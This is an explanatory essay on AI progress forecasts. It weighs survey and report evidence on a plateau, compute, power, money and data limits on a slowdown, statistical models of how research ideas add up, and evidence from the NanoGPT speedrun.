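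The harm may come later, when the current approach stalls and nobody has kept developing an alternative, but a study of past papers can't show that in advance. The results for AI itself are also better than the headline finding suggests, because after each breakthrough AI gained more new nouns than the rest of computer science and lost fewer. Some of the narrowing may therefore reflect AI crowding out research on computer systems and theory, rather than AI researchers all working on the same thing. That would matter much more if the next breakthrough needed ideas from those neglected fields than if researchers could build it from existing ideas within AI, as they did with the Transformer.

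### Doubting scale and predicting a plateau

People who expect a stall often cite expert opinion, especially a figure from the survey in the AAAI report. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. According to the report, 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

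The 76 percent figure may be based on far fewer than 475 people. AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions about, and about 55 percent chose reasoning while 31 percent chose AI with a physical body. If the share who chose the AGI questions was in that range, roughly 150 to 260 people answered them. Those people may also hold stronger views about AGI than the respondents who skipped the topic.

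The result changed as other people retold it. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* describes the question as one about scaling up large language models, but the report's wording covers current AI approaches in general. The phrase "dead end" also goes beyond the result, because an approach can be insufficient by itself and still supply most of what a successor needs, as pretraining did for reasoning models.

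The survey is evidence for a plateau only if one also assumes that developers will do little except scale what they have, and that AI will nearly stop improving as a result. The 76 percent figure measures neither assumption. Altman describes progress as 200 medium-sized things multiplied together rather than scaling alone, so a respondent who agreed with him could have answered "very unlikely". So could someone who expects AI to improve for decades without ever matching people at everything. AGI is also a stricter standard than transformative AI.

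The survey's date also matters, because AAAI carried it out between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, when reasoning models were only beginning to appear. The survey is reasonable evidence that most respondents thought AGI would require new ideas as well as more scale. Many people who expect progress to compound think so too.

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, and a panel of 12 published its third report in November 2026. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI over the past five years but warns that scaling is running into limits on data and compute. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) explains that new, high-quality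 data are getting scarce and that frontier models need too much expensive compute.

According to Constantin, the AI100 panel expects scaling to give way to smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. Constantin's headline could be read as predicting a plateau, but this shift is closer to the overlapping methods of the compounding view than to a halt. It also fits the AI Index, from the same Stanford institute, which Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports as listing among its top takeaways that capability is accelerating, not plateauing. One method can run short of inputs while AI as a whole speeds up. The AI100 panel's last takeaway is that few people in 2021 predicted where AI would be today, and that if the current pace holds, the next five years should be just as surprising.

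## The case that progress will slow as compute growth slows

The AI100 panel thinks current methods will run short of data and compute, but this need not bring them to a halt. People who predict a slowdown doubt that the economy can keep multiplying those resources every year for much longer, so they expect progress to continue more slowly from around 2030.

### Logarithmic returns

Each further gain in capability seems to take a fixed multiple of the resources behind the last one. If E is effective compute, a simple version of the claim is

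capability = k · log10(E)

where k is the number of points that a tenfold increase adds on some scale. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, capability rises by k · log10(g) points a year. While g stays the same, capability follows a straight line over time, even though the resources behind it grow exponentially. When g falls, the line becomes less steep but keeps rising, and it goes flat only if g falls all the way to 1.

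Better chips alone would keep g above 1. AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so a company with a constant budget could buy exponentially more compute over time. Progress could therefore continue for decades even with strongly diminishing returns.

The formula is only a rule of thumb. Benchmark scores often rise linearly with the logarithm of compute until they get close to the maximum. Equal reductions in pretraining loss, however, take growing multiples of compute, while the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has grown exponentially over time. Because no scale of capability has units of equal size, "progress is linear" doesn't mean much by itself. The dependence on g still holds on any scale, because any gains from the next tenfold increase in effective compute will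 come later if effective compute grows more slowly.

### How much slower

If each year training compute quadruples and better software triples what each unit of compute achieves, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. That is log10(12) = 1.08 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The table compares this with three slower cases.

| Compute growth per year | Software growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Pace | Years to gain a factor of 1,000 |
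|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3x | 1.08 | 100% | 2.8 |
| 2.5x | 3x | 0.88 | 81% | 3.4 |
| 1.4x | 3x | 0.62 | 58% | 4.8 |
| 1.4x | 1.5x | 0.32 | 30% | 9.3 |

In the third row, compute growth collapses but AI progress continues at more than half its old pace, because software is still improving. The last row assumes that software progress slows too, which could happen because researchers need compute to test ideas and some methods help only in large models. At 30 percent of the old pace, an improvement that used to take two and a half years would take more than eight. Many users would call that a plateau, especially if companies spread the improvement over dozens of small releases.

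The results depend more on the assumed rate of software improvement than on the assumed growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. Starting from fivefold growth instead of fourfold lowers the 58 percent figure to 53 and the 30 percent figure to 27. But if software improves tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and keeps doing so, AI progress retains 72 percent of its pace when compute growth falls to 1.4x a year. If software improves 1.9x a year, the rate Patel and Han measured in small models, progress retains 48 percent.

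Compute growth would also take years to fall that far. Suppose the computing power added each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually, and then spending goes flat while chips keep getting 30 percent better per dollar each year. If owners retire no chips, total computing power grows 1.8-fold in the first year of flat spending, 1.6-fold in the second, 1.5-fold in the third and 1.4-fold in the fourth.

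### The years to 2030

Nobody knows how much effective compute transformative AI requires. If the threshold could be almost anywhere above today's level, the chance of crossing it in a given year depends on how far AI advances that year, so it is highest while inputs are growing fastest. A 10 percent chance per year at today's pace would fall to about 3 percent at the pace in the table's last row.

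Since early 2025, some forecasters have concluded from this that either AI will become capable enough by about 2030 to pay for its own further development and do much of the research, or progress will slow markedly between 2028 and 2032. They have treated the two outcomes as roughly equally likely.

Suppose the current pace lasts until the end of 2029. If transformative AI needs five more orders of magnitude of effective compute, counting from the end of 2026, it would arrive in mid-2031 without a slowdown. If progress after 2029 fell to 58 percent of the current pace, it would arrive in late 2032, and at 30 percent, in mid-2035. If it needs eight orders of magnitude, the dates are 2034, 2037 and late 2044. A slowdown around 2030 would therefore delay transformative AI by a few years if the threshold is near and by as much as a decade if it is far away. These dates assume that resources keep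 growing exponentially and that more effective compute is enough to reach the threshold, though people who expect a stall deny the second assumption.

### Chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, as of the quarter that ended in July.

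The leading companies' compute has grown faster than the world's supply of chips because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of that year. If they have 20 percent and quadruple their compute annually while the world's triples, they will use about 80 percent within five years. The world's capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch AI's *AI chips* covers, and at that rate the two companies would reach 80 percent sooner, in early 2029.

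Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects something similar. The title of his conversation with the podcaster, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), gives the date. Once the two companies have most of the chips, their compute can grow only about as fast as the industry's. If the industry's compute were still growing 2.5-fold a year, AI progress would keep 81 percent of its pace, so this limit alone would produce a mild slowdown.

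TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has had a similar reserve in the factory capacity it uses for other chips. In early 2025, its most advanced factories still served mostly phone makers, and by one estimate it could comfortably have made five times as many AI chips. By July 2026, AI chips brought in about a third of its revenue (Morgan, 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). If revenue is a fair guide to capacity, switching everything else to AI would at most triple AI chip output, which is about 14 months of growth at the current rate. Further growth would have to come from better chips and new factories. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026 while customers kept asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

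One reply is that chip sales, measured in arithmetic operations, understate what the chips can do. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters and its record of the conversation from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* takes memory and the links between chips into account. On that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

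This also helps training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts. But once memory is fast enough, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) concludes that whichever of the two grows more slowly will set the long-run pace. It also finds that demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year while the capacity to supply them is growing 3.4-fold, though its measures of demand are rough.

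Companies therefore have to choose between using compute to serve customers and using it to train new models. Dylan Patel sees them moving compute toward research, which lets training compute grow faster than total compute for a while. This growth runs out once there is little compute left to move. Growth from taking a larger share of the world's chips, or of TSMC's factory capacity, has the same kind of limit.

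### Power

The power requirements and hardware costs of the leading AI supercomputers have doubled every year, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, the largest one in 2030 will need about 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI names SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest AI data center so far, and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates the site's power capacity for computing equipment at 946 megawatts as of September 2026.

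The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects total supply to grow much more slowly than that. It projects that under governments' stated policies, data centers worldwide will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). The IEA says that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are already holding back growth, and that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support.

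These figures give a rough estimate of how fast compute can grow. Three quarters of the increase is about 375 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of 43 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the power draw of AI chips sold by about the end of 2025 at over 10 gigawatts, before the overheads of servers and buildings. Depending on those overheads, AI's power use would grow by 30 to 40 percent a year to 2030, whereas OpenAI tripled its capacity in both 2024 and 2025. New chips also do about a third more computing per watt each year, judging by the gap between OpenAI's growth in power and in compute. Together, these rates would allow compute to grow 1.7- to 1.9-fold a year. If software efficiency still triples each year, AI would progress at about two thirds of its current pace.

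This estimate could easily be too low. The IEA bases its projection on stated policies, and companies with enough money can build their own power plants or move to places with spare electricity. Adding power quickly is expensive, but power is a small enough part of the cost of AI that a shortage would probably raise prices before it stopped construction.

### Money

Investment in AI chips and data centers will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output, according to Epoch AI. It takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading the construction. If chips improve by 30 percent a year, investors would have to triple their spending annually to keep world compute growing fourfold a year. Spending would then rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $30 trillion in 2030, more than a quarter of today's world economy.

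Nobody in this debate expects investors to spend that much unless AI has already transformed the economy. Dylan Patel forecasts spending of more than $2 trillion in 2028, up from a little over $1 trillion in 2026. That is growth of about 40 percent a year, and because chips are also improving, each year's spending would buy about 1.8 times as much computing power as the previous year's. This is close to the estimate from electricity, but the two are not fully independent because energy forecasters and chip analysts look at many of the same construction plans.

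Revenue has so far grown quickly enough to weaken the earlier argument that AI companies would never earn enough to justify training runs costing more than $10 billion, and that progress would therefore slow massively after about 2028. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter. Its revenue was already running at a reported $65 billion a year by the end of July.

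Dylan Patel adds that Anthropic became profitable in the second quarter. A megawatt of computing costs roughly $10 million to $15 million, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. At those margins, a company can pay for more of its growth without investors' money.

Still, $105 billion is about a tenth of what the industry invests in a year. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since data centers last for several years and many of them serve other companies, but revenue has to keep multiplying to support the spending Dylan Patel forecasts. Customers pay more because models keep getting better, so a slowdown in capability could reduce revenue growth and then investment, slowing capability further. Since 2023 the same loop has run in the other direction, with better models raising revenue and investment.

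Epoch AI expects that within a few years the leading companies will slow their compute growth, dominate the industry, or both. It sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because companies with constant budgets would still add to their stock of chips for years, and researchers can train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

### Text

Larger training runs need more text as well as more chips. According to the Chinchilla study, model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so quadrupling compute calls for about twice as much text. People don't write twice as much good text each year. In 2025, forecasters expected the supply to last beyond 2026, and probably long enough for a 2028 run with about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute. The AI100 panel, however, thinks the shortage has already begun.

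If other limits reduced compute growth to 1.4x a year, a developer following the same recipe would need only 18 percent more text each year. A shortage of text matters most if chips, power and money remain plentiful, so adding up the effects of all four limits would be a mistake.

Developers can also stretch the supply of text by training on it several times, filtering it better, or having models write more. Where answers can be checked, as in mathematics, a developer can give a model 100,000 problems, keep the solutions that reach the right answer, and train the next model on them. That model solves harder problems, and its solutions become more training data. These solutions can be better than ordinary web text because they include all the reasoning and end in an answer known to be correct. Patel and Han's experiment suggests that better data can make up for having a good deal less of it.

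These methods ease the limit on text, but they need compute. A model has to generate every synthetic page and every attempt at a problem, including the many that fail. Developers who run out of text can therefore use these methods to make up for the shortage only while they can get more chips.

Reinforcement learning has also been unusually easy to scale up. That stage of training for DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, probably cost only about $1 million, when the largest companies could afford $1 billion. They could increase spending on it a thousandfold without building anything new. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of a company's compute, it can't grow much faster than the company's total compute.

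### Erdil's forecast of 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He still expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Erdil expects a longer wait mainly because he doubts there will be a "software-only singularity". In that scenario, compute is fixed, and data is roughly fixed apart from what models generate. Better AI systems use those resources more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better systems, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it stops. Ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify high confidence in this scenario and gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance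 within three years. Without such a loop, AI progress has to wait for more chips and data.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts the chance above 50 percent. He thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects weaknesses such as needing far more data than people do to disappear fairly quickly after that.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Erdil said he expected AI that could do everything a remote worker does in around 2045. His median for full automation is now only about five years earlier. The rapid progress since the podcast doesn't refute his reason for expecting a slowdown later, because compute has grown quickly throughout that period.

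In the worked example, if compute growth fell from 4x to 1.4x a year, software would have to improve 8.6x a year instead of 3x to keep AI progressing at its current pace. Kokotajlo expects automated research to improve software much faster than that. Erdil thinks it might, but his median forecast doesn't assume it will.

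## How uncertain research ideas add up

Forecasts of a slowdown depend heavily on how fast software improves, and software improves through ideas that usually fail. These ideas may still add up to predictable progress, even a tripling of efficiency every year, if a field tests enough of them and they don't all fail together. Similarly, an insurer can't tell which houses will burn down, but it can forecast the year's claims quite well as long as houses mostly burn one at a time.

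### Why many long shots can be predictable

Suppose a company tests 100 ideas, each with a 10 percent chance of working regardless of whether the others work. Suppose also that each success has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2, about the size Amodei gives for the small improvements that companies find regularly. A researcher who spends a year on a single idea will probably find that it doesn't work, but the company will probably get about 10 successes, which multiply to a gain of about 6.2.

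Because the gains multiply, their logarithms add, which makes the total easier to analyze. If S ideas succeed, the total gain G is

G = 1.2^S, or ln G = S · ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18 · S

With n ideas and a success probability of p, the expected number of successes is n·p = 10. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(n·p·(1 − p)) = √9 = 3. The company has about a three in four chance of landing within one standard deviation of the expected number, which means 7 to 13 successes and a total gain of 3.6x to 10.7x. Its chance of gaining less than 2x is below 1 percent, and its chance of having no successes is about 1 in 38,000.

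Nobody can name any of the ten successes in advance, but the total is still unlikely to be small. Being unable to name the next discovery is therefore poor evidence for a plateau.

The example assumes a success rate of 10 percent, though. It shows that bad luck alone is unlikely to stop a field with plenty of decent ideas, but not that AI research has such ideas or will keep having them. The result also changes a great deal if the other assumptions are dropped.

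### Ideas that fail together

Suppose that one unknown fact about the world affects all 100 ideas, and is equally likely to give each of them a 2 percent or an 18 percent chance of working. The expected number of successes is still 10. But the company now gets either about 2 successes, for a total of 1.4x, or about 18 successes, for a total of 27x, and hardly ever gets 6.2x.

If q is the success rate that the ideas share, the variance of the number of successes (the square of the standard deviation) is

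Var(S) = n · E[q(1 − q)] + n² · Var(q)

where E means the average over the possible values of q. The term with n comes from ordinary luck, and the term with n² comes from not knowing q. Testing more ideas makes luck less important relative to the total, but it does nothing about q. The table gives the standard deviation of the number of successes, with its size relative to the expected number in brackets.

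| Ideas tested | Expected successes | Spread if independent | Spread with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 (95%) | 1.2 (121%) |
| 100 | 10 | 3 (30%) | 8.5 (85%) |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9.5 (9.5%) | 81 (81%) |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 801 (80%) |

A field that tests 10,000 independent ideas can forecast its progress very closely, but if the ideas' success depends on the shared cause, adding ideas beyond the first hundred barely improves the forecast.

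Even weak links between pairs of ideas can have this effect. In the example, learning that one idea worked raises the chance that another will work from 10 percent to only 16 percent, a correlation of 0.07. Researchers comparing pairs of ideas would have trouble noticing such a weak link.

In AI research, dependence on the same computing power and training method could be such a shared cause. Limited compute could also lead researchers to overlook good ideas, because some may look useless in small tests and help only in large models, as Gundlach and colleagues point out.

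Past results can quickly show which success rate AI research has had so far, but they are less help in predicting whether that rate will last. If 5 of the first 30 ideas work, that result is almost 700 times as likely under a success rate of 18 percent as under a rate of 2 percent. A decade of successes therefore rules out any serious worry that the rate has been 2 percent all along. But the shared rate could still drop, and every past success would come from before the drop. In these terms, people who expect a stall are predicting a change in q.

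Researchers can protect their field by working on approaches that don't depend on the same things. That is another reason to worry about the narrowing of research topics since 2017.

### Gains that overlap

Multiplying the gains also assumes that each idea helps by the same factor regardless of which other ideas are used. That assumption fails when two ideas fix the same weakness. If a better optimizer and a better way of scaling the numbers inside a network both make training more stable, a model that already has one gains less from the other.

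Gundlach and colleagues measured this with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one component from a model and see how much worse it does. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Compared with an older version, the modern placement and type of normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network at a manageable size, reduced the compute needed by up to 1.87x. A newer way of representing word order reduced it by 1.44x and a newer activation function by 1.17x. The choice of learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly training adjusts the parameters, made less than 5 percent difference.

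They then built a model with four such changes reversed at once. Multiplying the separate estimates gave a predicted efficiency gain of 3.55x for the modern version, but the measured gain was 1.33x. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that was standard before 2017. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x.

In logarithms, 7.9x is about two thirds of 21.7x. The same shrinkage turns the company's 6.2x into 3.4x:

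6.2^(ln 7.9 / ln 21.7) = 6.2^0.67 ≈ 3.4

The discount based on the four newer changes is much larger and would leave the company with only 1.5x. But these discounts are rough. The 1.33x comes from curves fitted to many training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues used the individual runs instead, they got 2.7x, which would leave the company with 4.2x. All the models were also very small.

Their explanation is that removing a part from a finished design exaggerates the part's importance. If a mechanic put a Model T engine in a modern car, the car might run worse than the original Model T did, because the other parts weren't designed for that engine. Anyone who used that car to judge a century of engine improvements would overrate them, and would also overrate improvements to the gearbox and tires by testing them the same way.

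A company that adds ideas one at a time can multiply its recorded gains to get the true total, because it measures each new idea on top of everything it has already adopted. When ideas overlap, one that gave 1.2x on last year's model might give only 1.1x on this year's. Ideas can also make each other more effective. Adam, now a standard optimizer, made Transformers more efficient, whereas most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers. A change of architecture can therefore make an idea useful after researchers had tried and dropped it.

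Overlap between ideas reduces their total gain but doesn't make it much less predictable, because a company can measure how much gain it usually loses to overlap and plan for that loss. Overlap is therefore less of a threat to the compounding view than a shared cause of failure is.

### When a few ideas carry most of the gain

In the example, each success gives a 1.2x gain. Suppose instead that the company has only ten ideas, each with a 10 percent chance of a 6.2x gain. The average logarithmic gain is the same, but the company now has a 35 percent chance of making no progress in a year, which would be extremely unlikely in the original example. It also has a 39 percent chance of a 6.2x gain and a 26 percent chance of a gain of at least 38x.

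Statisticians say that a distribution has a heavy tail if very large values, though rare, are common enough to make up much of the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a value above x is

P(value > x) = x^(−β)

for x of 1 or more. A smaller β means a heavier tail. With β = 3, a value above 10 has a chance of 1 in 1,000, and with β = 1.5 the chance is about 1 in 32.

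When a distribution has heavy tails, it takes more observations to estimate its average reliably. For ordinary distributions, halving the error in an average takes four times as many observations. If the logarithms of the gains follow a Pareto distribution with β = 1.5, it takes eight times as many, and the estimate can still jump whenever a new, very large gain occurs. A few decades of AI research, with perhaps a handful of very large ideas, would then be weak evidence of the long-run pace. Most periods don't include the very largest ideas, so an average taken from one period is more likely to be too low than too high.

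### Why ideas get harder to find

Researchers tend to try easy ideas before hard ones. But gains can become rarer even if the ideas people try stay just as good, because each new idea has to beat a higher standard.

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, built an economic model on this point. Researchers search for production techniques by drawing at random from a probability distribution, and each industry uses the best technique found so far. Applied to AI, each draw would be a complete training recipe. If the draws are independent and the distribution never changes, the chance that the next one beats all K earlier ones is

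1 / (K + 1)

which is 10 percent after 9 draws, 1 percent after 99, and 0.1 percent after 999. To keep finding improvements at a steady pace, researchers have to keep multiplying the number of things they try. Kortum used this to explain why US patenting had stayed roughly constant over forty years in which the number of people doing industrial research rose sharply.

The size of each improvement depends on the tail of the distribution. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) shows that if the quality of recipes follows a Pareto distribution with tail exponent β, the quality of the best of K recipes grows roughly in proportion to K^(1/β). With β = 2, a field must try four times as many recipes to double the quality of the best one. If the total number tried doubles every year, the best recipe improves 1.41x a year for as long as the doubling continues.

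Suppose instead that the field tests the same number of recipes every year. Its total doubles between year 10 and year 20, so its best result improves 1.41x over that decade. Progress is slower still if the distribution has a thinner tail, such as an exponential, because each doubling of the number of draws adds only a fixed amount to the best result. Even a search that grows exponentially then improves the best result by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. In this model, slower growth in the compute available for experiments also reduces software progress, even if researchers remain as capable and their ideas as good.

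Weitzman (1998) offers a more hopeful theory in *Recombinant Growth*, comparing research to an agricultural station that cross-pollinates existing plants to get better varieties. New ideas are combinations of old ones, so each new idea creates more combinations to try. If a training recipe can include or leave out each of 21 techniques, there are 2^21, or about 2.1 million, possible recipes, and one more technique doubles that number.

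The number of possible combinations is therefore rarely the limit. *Recombinant Growth* mainly argues that growth depends on how many potential ideas people can develop into something usable. If each of the 2.1 million recipes took three minutes to test, one machine would need 12 years. Jones also recalls that the economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of these combinations aren't like chicken ice cream.

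Jones combines the two theories. If the number of techniques whose combinations researchers have evaluated grows exponentially, the number of recipes grows so quickly that even a thin-tailed distribution gives exponential progress. In Kortum's model a constant flow of fairly large ideas sustains growth, while in Jones's the ideas are small and their number has to keep rising. Jones finds that the numbers of patents and academic publications have risen sharply over time, which favors the model with many small ideas.

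For AI, the weak point in the hopeful version is evaluating the combinations. No company trains a frontier model 2.1 million times, so companies rely on small experiments and on researchers' judgment about which combinations are worth testing. Better judgment raises the success rate without more compute, but the combinatorial theory by itself gives no reason to expect judgment to improve.

Suppose the company with 100 ideas keeps testing batches of 100, and each success gives a 1.2x gain. The table gives the typical total gain if the success rate stays at 10 percent, if it falls to 10 percent divided by the batch number (5 percent in the second batch, 3.3 percent in the third), and if it halves with each batch.

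| Batches tested | Rate stays at 10% | Rate falls as 1/batch | Rate halves each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2x | 6.2x | 6.2x |
| 2 | 38x | 15x | 15x |
| 3 | 237x | 28x | 24x |
| 5 | 9,100x | 64x | 34x |
| 10 | 83 million x | 209x | 38x |

These correspond fairly well to the views that progress will compound, slow, or stall. When the rate falls as 1/batch, the same pattern as Kortum's chance of beating the record, the total grows ever more slowly but without limit. When the rate halves each time, the total can never pass 38x. After three batches the slowing and stalling cases are almost indistinguishable, because luck could easily account for the difference between 28x and 24x. At that point, someone could say with confidence that ideas were getting harder to find, but not whether there was a ceiling.

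### The NanoGPT speedrun

Companies rarely publish the ideas they try, but the NanoGPT speedrun keeps a detailed public record of ideas that worked in its contest. Entrants race to train a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss falls to 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The model has 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Entrants may change nearly anything except the text. They must also repeat the run often enough to show, at the 1 percent significance level, that their method reaches the target on average.

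METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, analyzed the contest in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, or about 4.6 percent per record. People have since cut the time to 79.7 seconds. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, published in June 2026, describes an AI system that went further. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* gives the system's time as 77.5 seconds, a speedup of about 35 times over the original.

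METR used an AI coding tool to help sort the records by originality. Shallow contributions, such as tuning a setting or upgrading a software library, and moderate ones, which took some expertise to adapt, together account for about 21x of the 31x gain, or 88 percent on a logarithmic scale. Ideas that METR rated as deep or as breakthroughs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. One breakthrough was Muon, an optimizer later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

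Much of the speedup came from work that the rest of the field had already done, so it is less clear support for the claim that small ideas add up than it first looks. Ideas that entrants imported directly from elsewhere contributed 6.7x, ideas they adapted from existing work contributed 3.0x, and ideas they invented during the contest contributed 1.6x. One "shallow" record cut the training time by 30 percent by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for running attention efficiently. The switch was easy, but it relied on a tool that had been hard to build.

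The early and late records differ greatly. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), the contest's home page, lists the time of each early record, and METR's figures cover the rest.

| | Records 1 to 20 | Records 21 to 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May 2024 to January 2025 | January 2025 to March 2026 |
| Training time | 45 to 2.99 minutes | 2.99 to 1.43 minutes |
| Speedup | 15x | 2.1x |
| Average gain per record | About 15% | About 1.3% |
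| Records that METR counts as inventions | 1 | 33% |

The records show clear signs of depletion. The average record after January 2025 was worth less than a tenth of the average record before it, even though the later entrants invented more. Records also came more often, at about four a month instead of two and a half. This pattern of more frequent but smaller finds is closer to Jones's model than to Kortum's. Still, a 2.1x gain in 14 months is a rate of 1.9x a year, which would not count as stagnation in most industries.

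Small gains also take many training runs to confirm, because results vary by chance. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many runs. That is inconvenient for a model that trains in three minutes and impossible for one that takes months, so frontier companies have to trust that small gains on small models carry over to large ones.

The tail of the distribution looks fairly light. The five largest steps among the first 20 records multiply to 5.0x, and all the other records to 6.3x. No step among the first 20 exceeded 1.5x, and several of the biggest combined two or more ideas. However, the contest is unlikely to produce a very large step, because entrants gain little from methods that pay off only in large models. Entrants to *Modded-NanoGPT* also can't change the training text, which was the source of the largest gains in Patel and Han's experiment.

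The contest once seemed to have plateaued. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a LessWrong post, the record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, after contributors had applied many optimizations. It then fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds in three months. A commenter on the post had thought the contest was saturated after its 15-fold improvement. By March 2026 the time had halved.

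Six months near the same record is probably too long to explain by bad luck, given how quickly records came before and after. Perhaps fewer people were trying, or they had all tried the same obvious ideas and needed a new approach. We can't tell which from the list of records, because it leaves out failed attempts. The difference matters because a stall is a plateau in the sense relevant to AI only if people keep trying.

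Because the failures are missing, we also can't use the speedrun to estimate p, the success rate in the portfolio calculation. Two experiments with AI agents, which log every attempt, give a rough idea of it. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes one in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent run 700 experiments on a small language model over two days. The agent found 20 improvements, a success rate of just under 3 percent. Together, they made a somewhat larger model train 11 percent faster, an average of about half a percent each.

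If each experiment is treated as an independent idea, the portfolio formula with those numbers implies that repeating the exercise would usually give a gain of between 8 and 14 percent. The compounding view depends on this kind of predictability, though the gains here are much smaller than in the 1.2x example. The assumption of independence is doubtful, since the agent learned from its earlier experiments.

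Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) covers a problem that people had already worked on more heavily. Two agents made about 10,000 runs on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. They lowered the record by 2 percent, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Many of those runs must have been variations on one idea, so the success rate per idea was higher than the rate per run, but each 1 percent improvement still took thousands of runs.

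The speedrun's biggest limitation as evidence about frontier models is that its gains may not carry over to larger models. Jordan, who founded the contest, thinks some of the methods are unlikely to scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. In an early test, Jordan used the October 2024 version of the code to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times the usual size. It matched the GPT-2 model of that size on a test of common sense for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline, a gain of 2.5x. On the small model, the same code was about 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the baseline, so roughly 70 percent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, carried over to the larger model.

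*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up by one of the researchers on the Gundlach study, also finds similar gains at the two sizes, slightly larger in the small model. It estimates that efficiency has improved by about 1.6x a year since 2019, with the data and model size held fixed. The researcher writes that progress in the contest can't continue indefinitely, but considers several more orders of magnitude of improvement in training efficiency entirely possible, particularly if entrants can make larger changes to the architecture.

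Some of the ideas have already proved useful outside the contest. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that training a model that beats GPT-2 now costs about $73, down from about $43,000 for the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, and that many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun. Cheaper hardware explains roughly a factor of 10 in this roughly 600-fold drop, which leaves a factor of about 60 for better methods and data.

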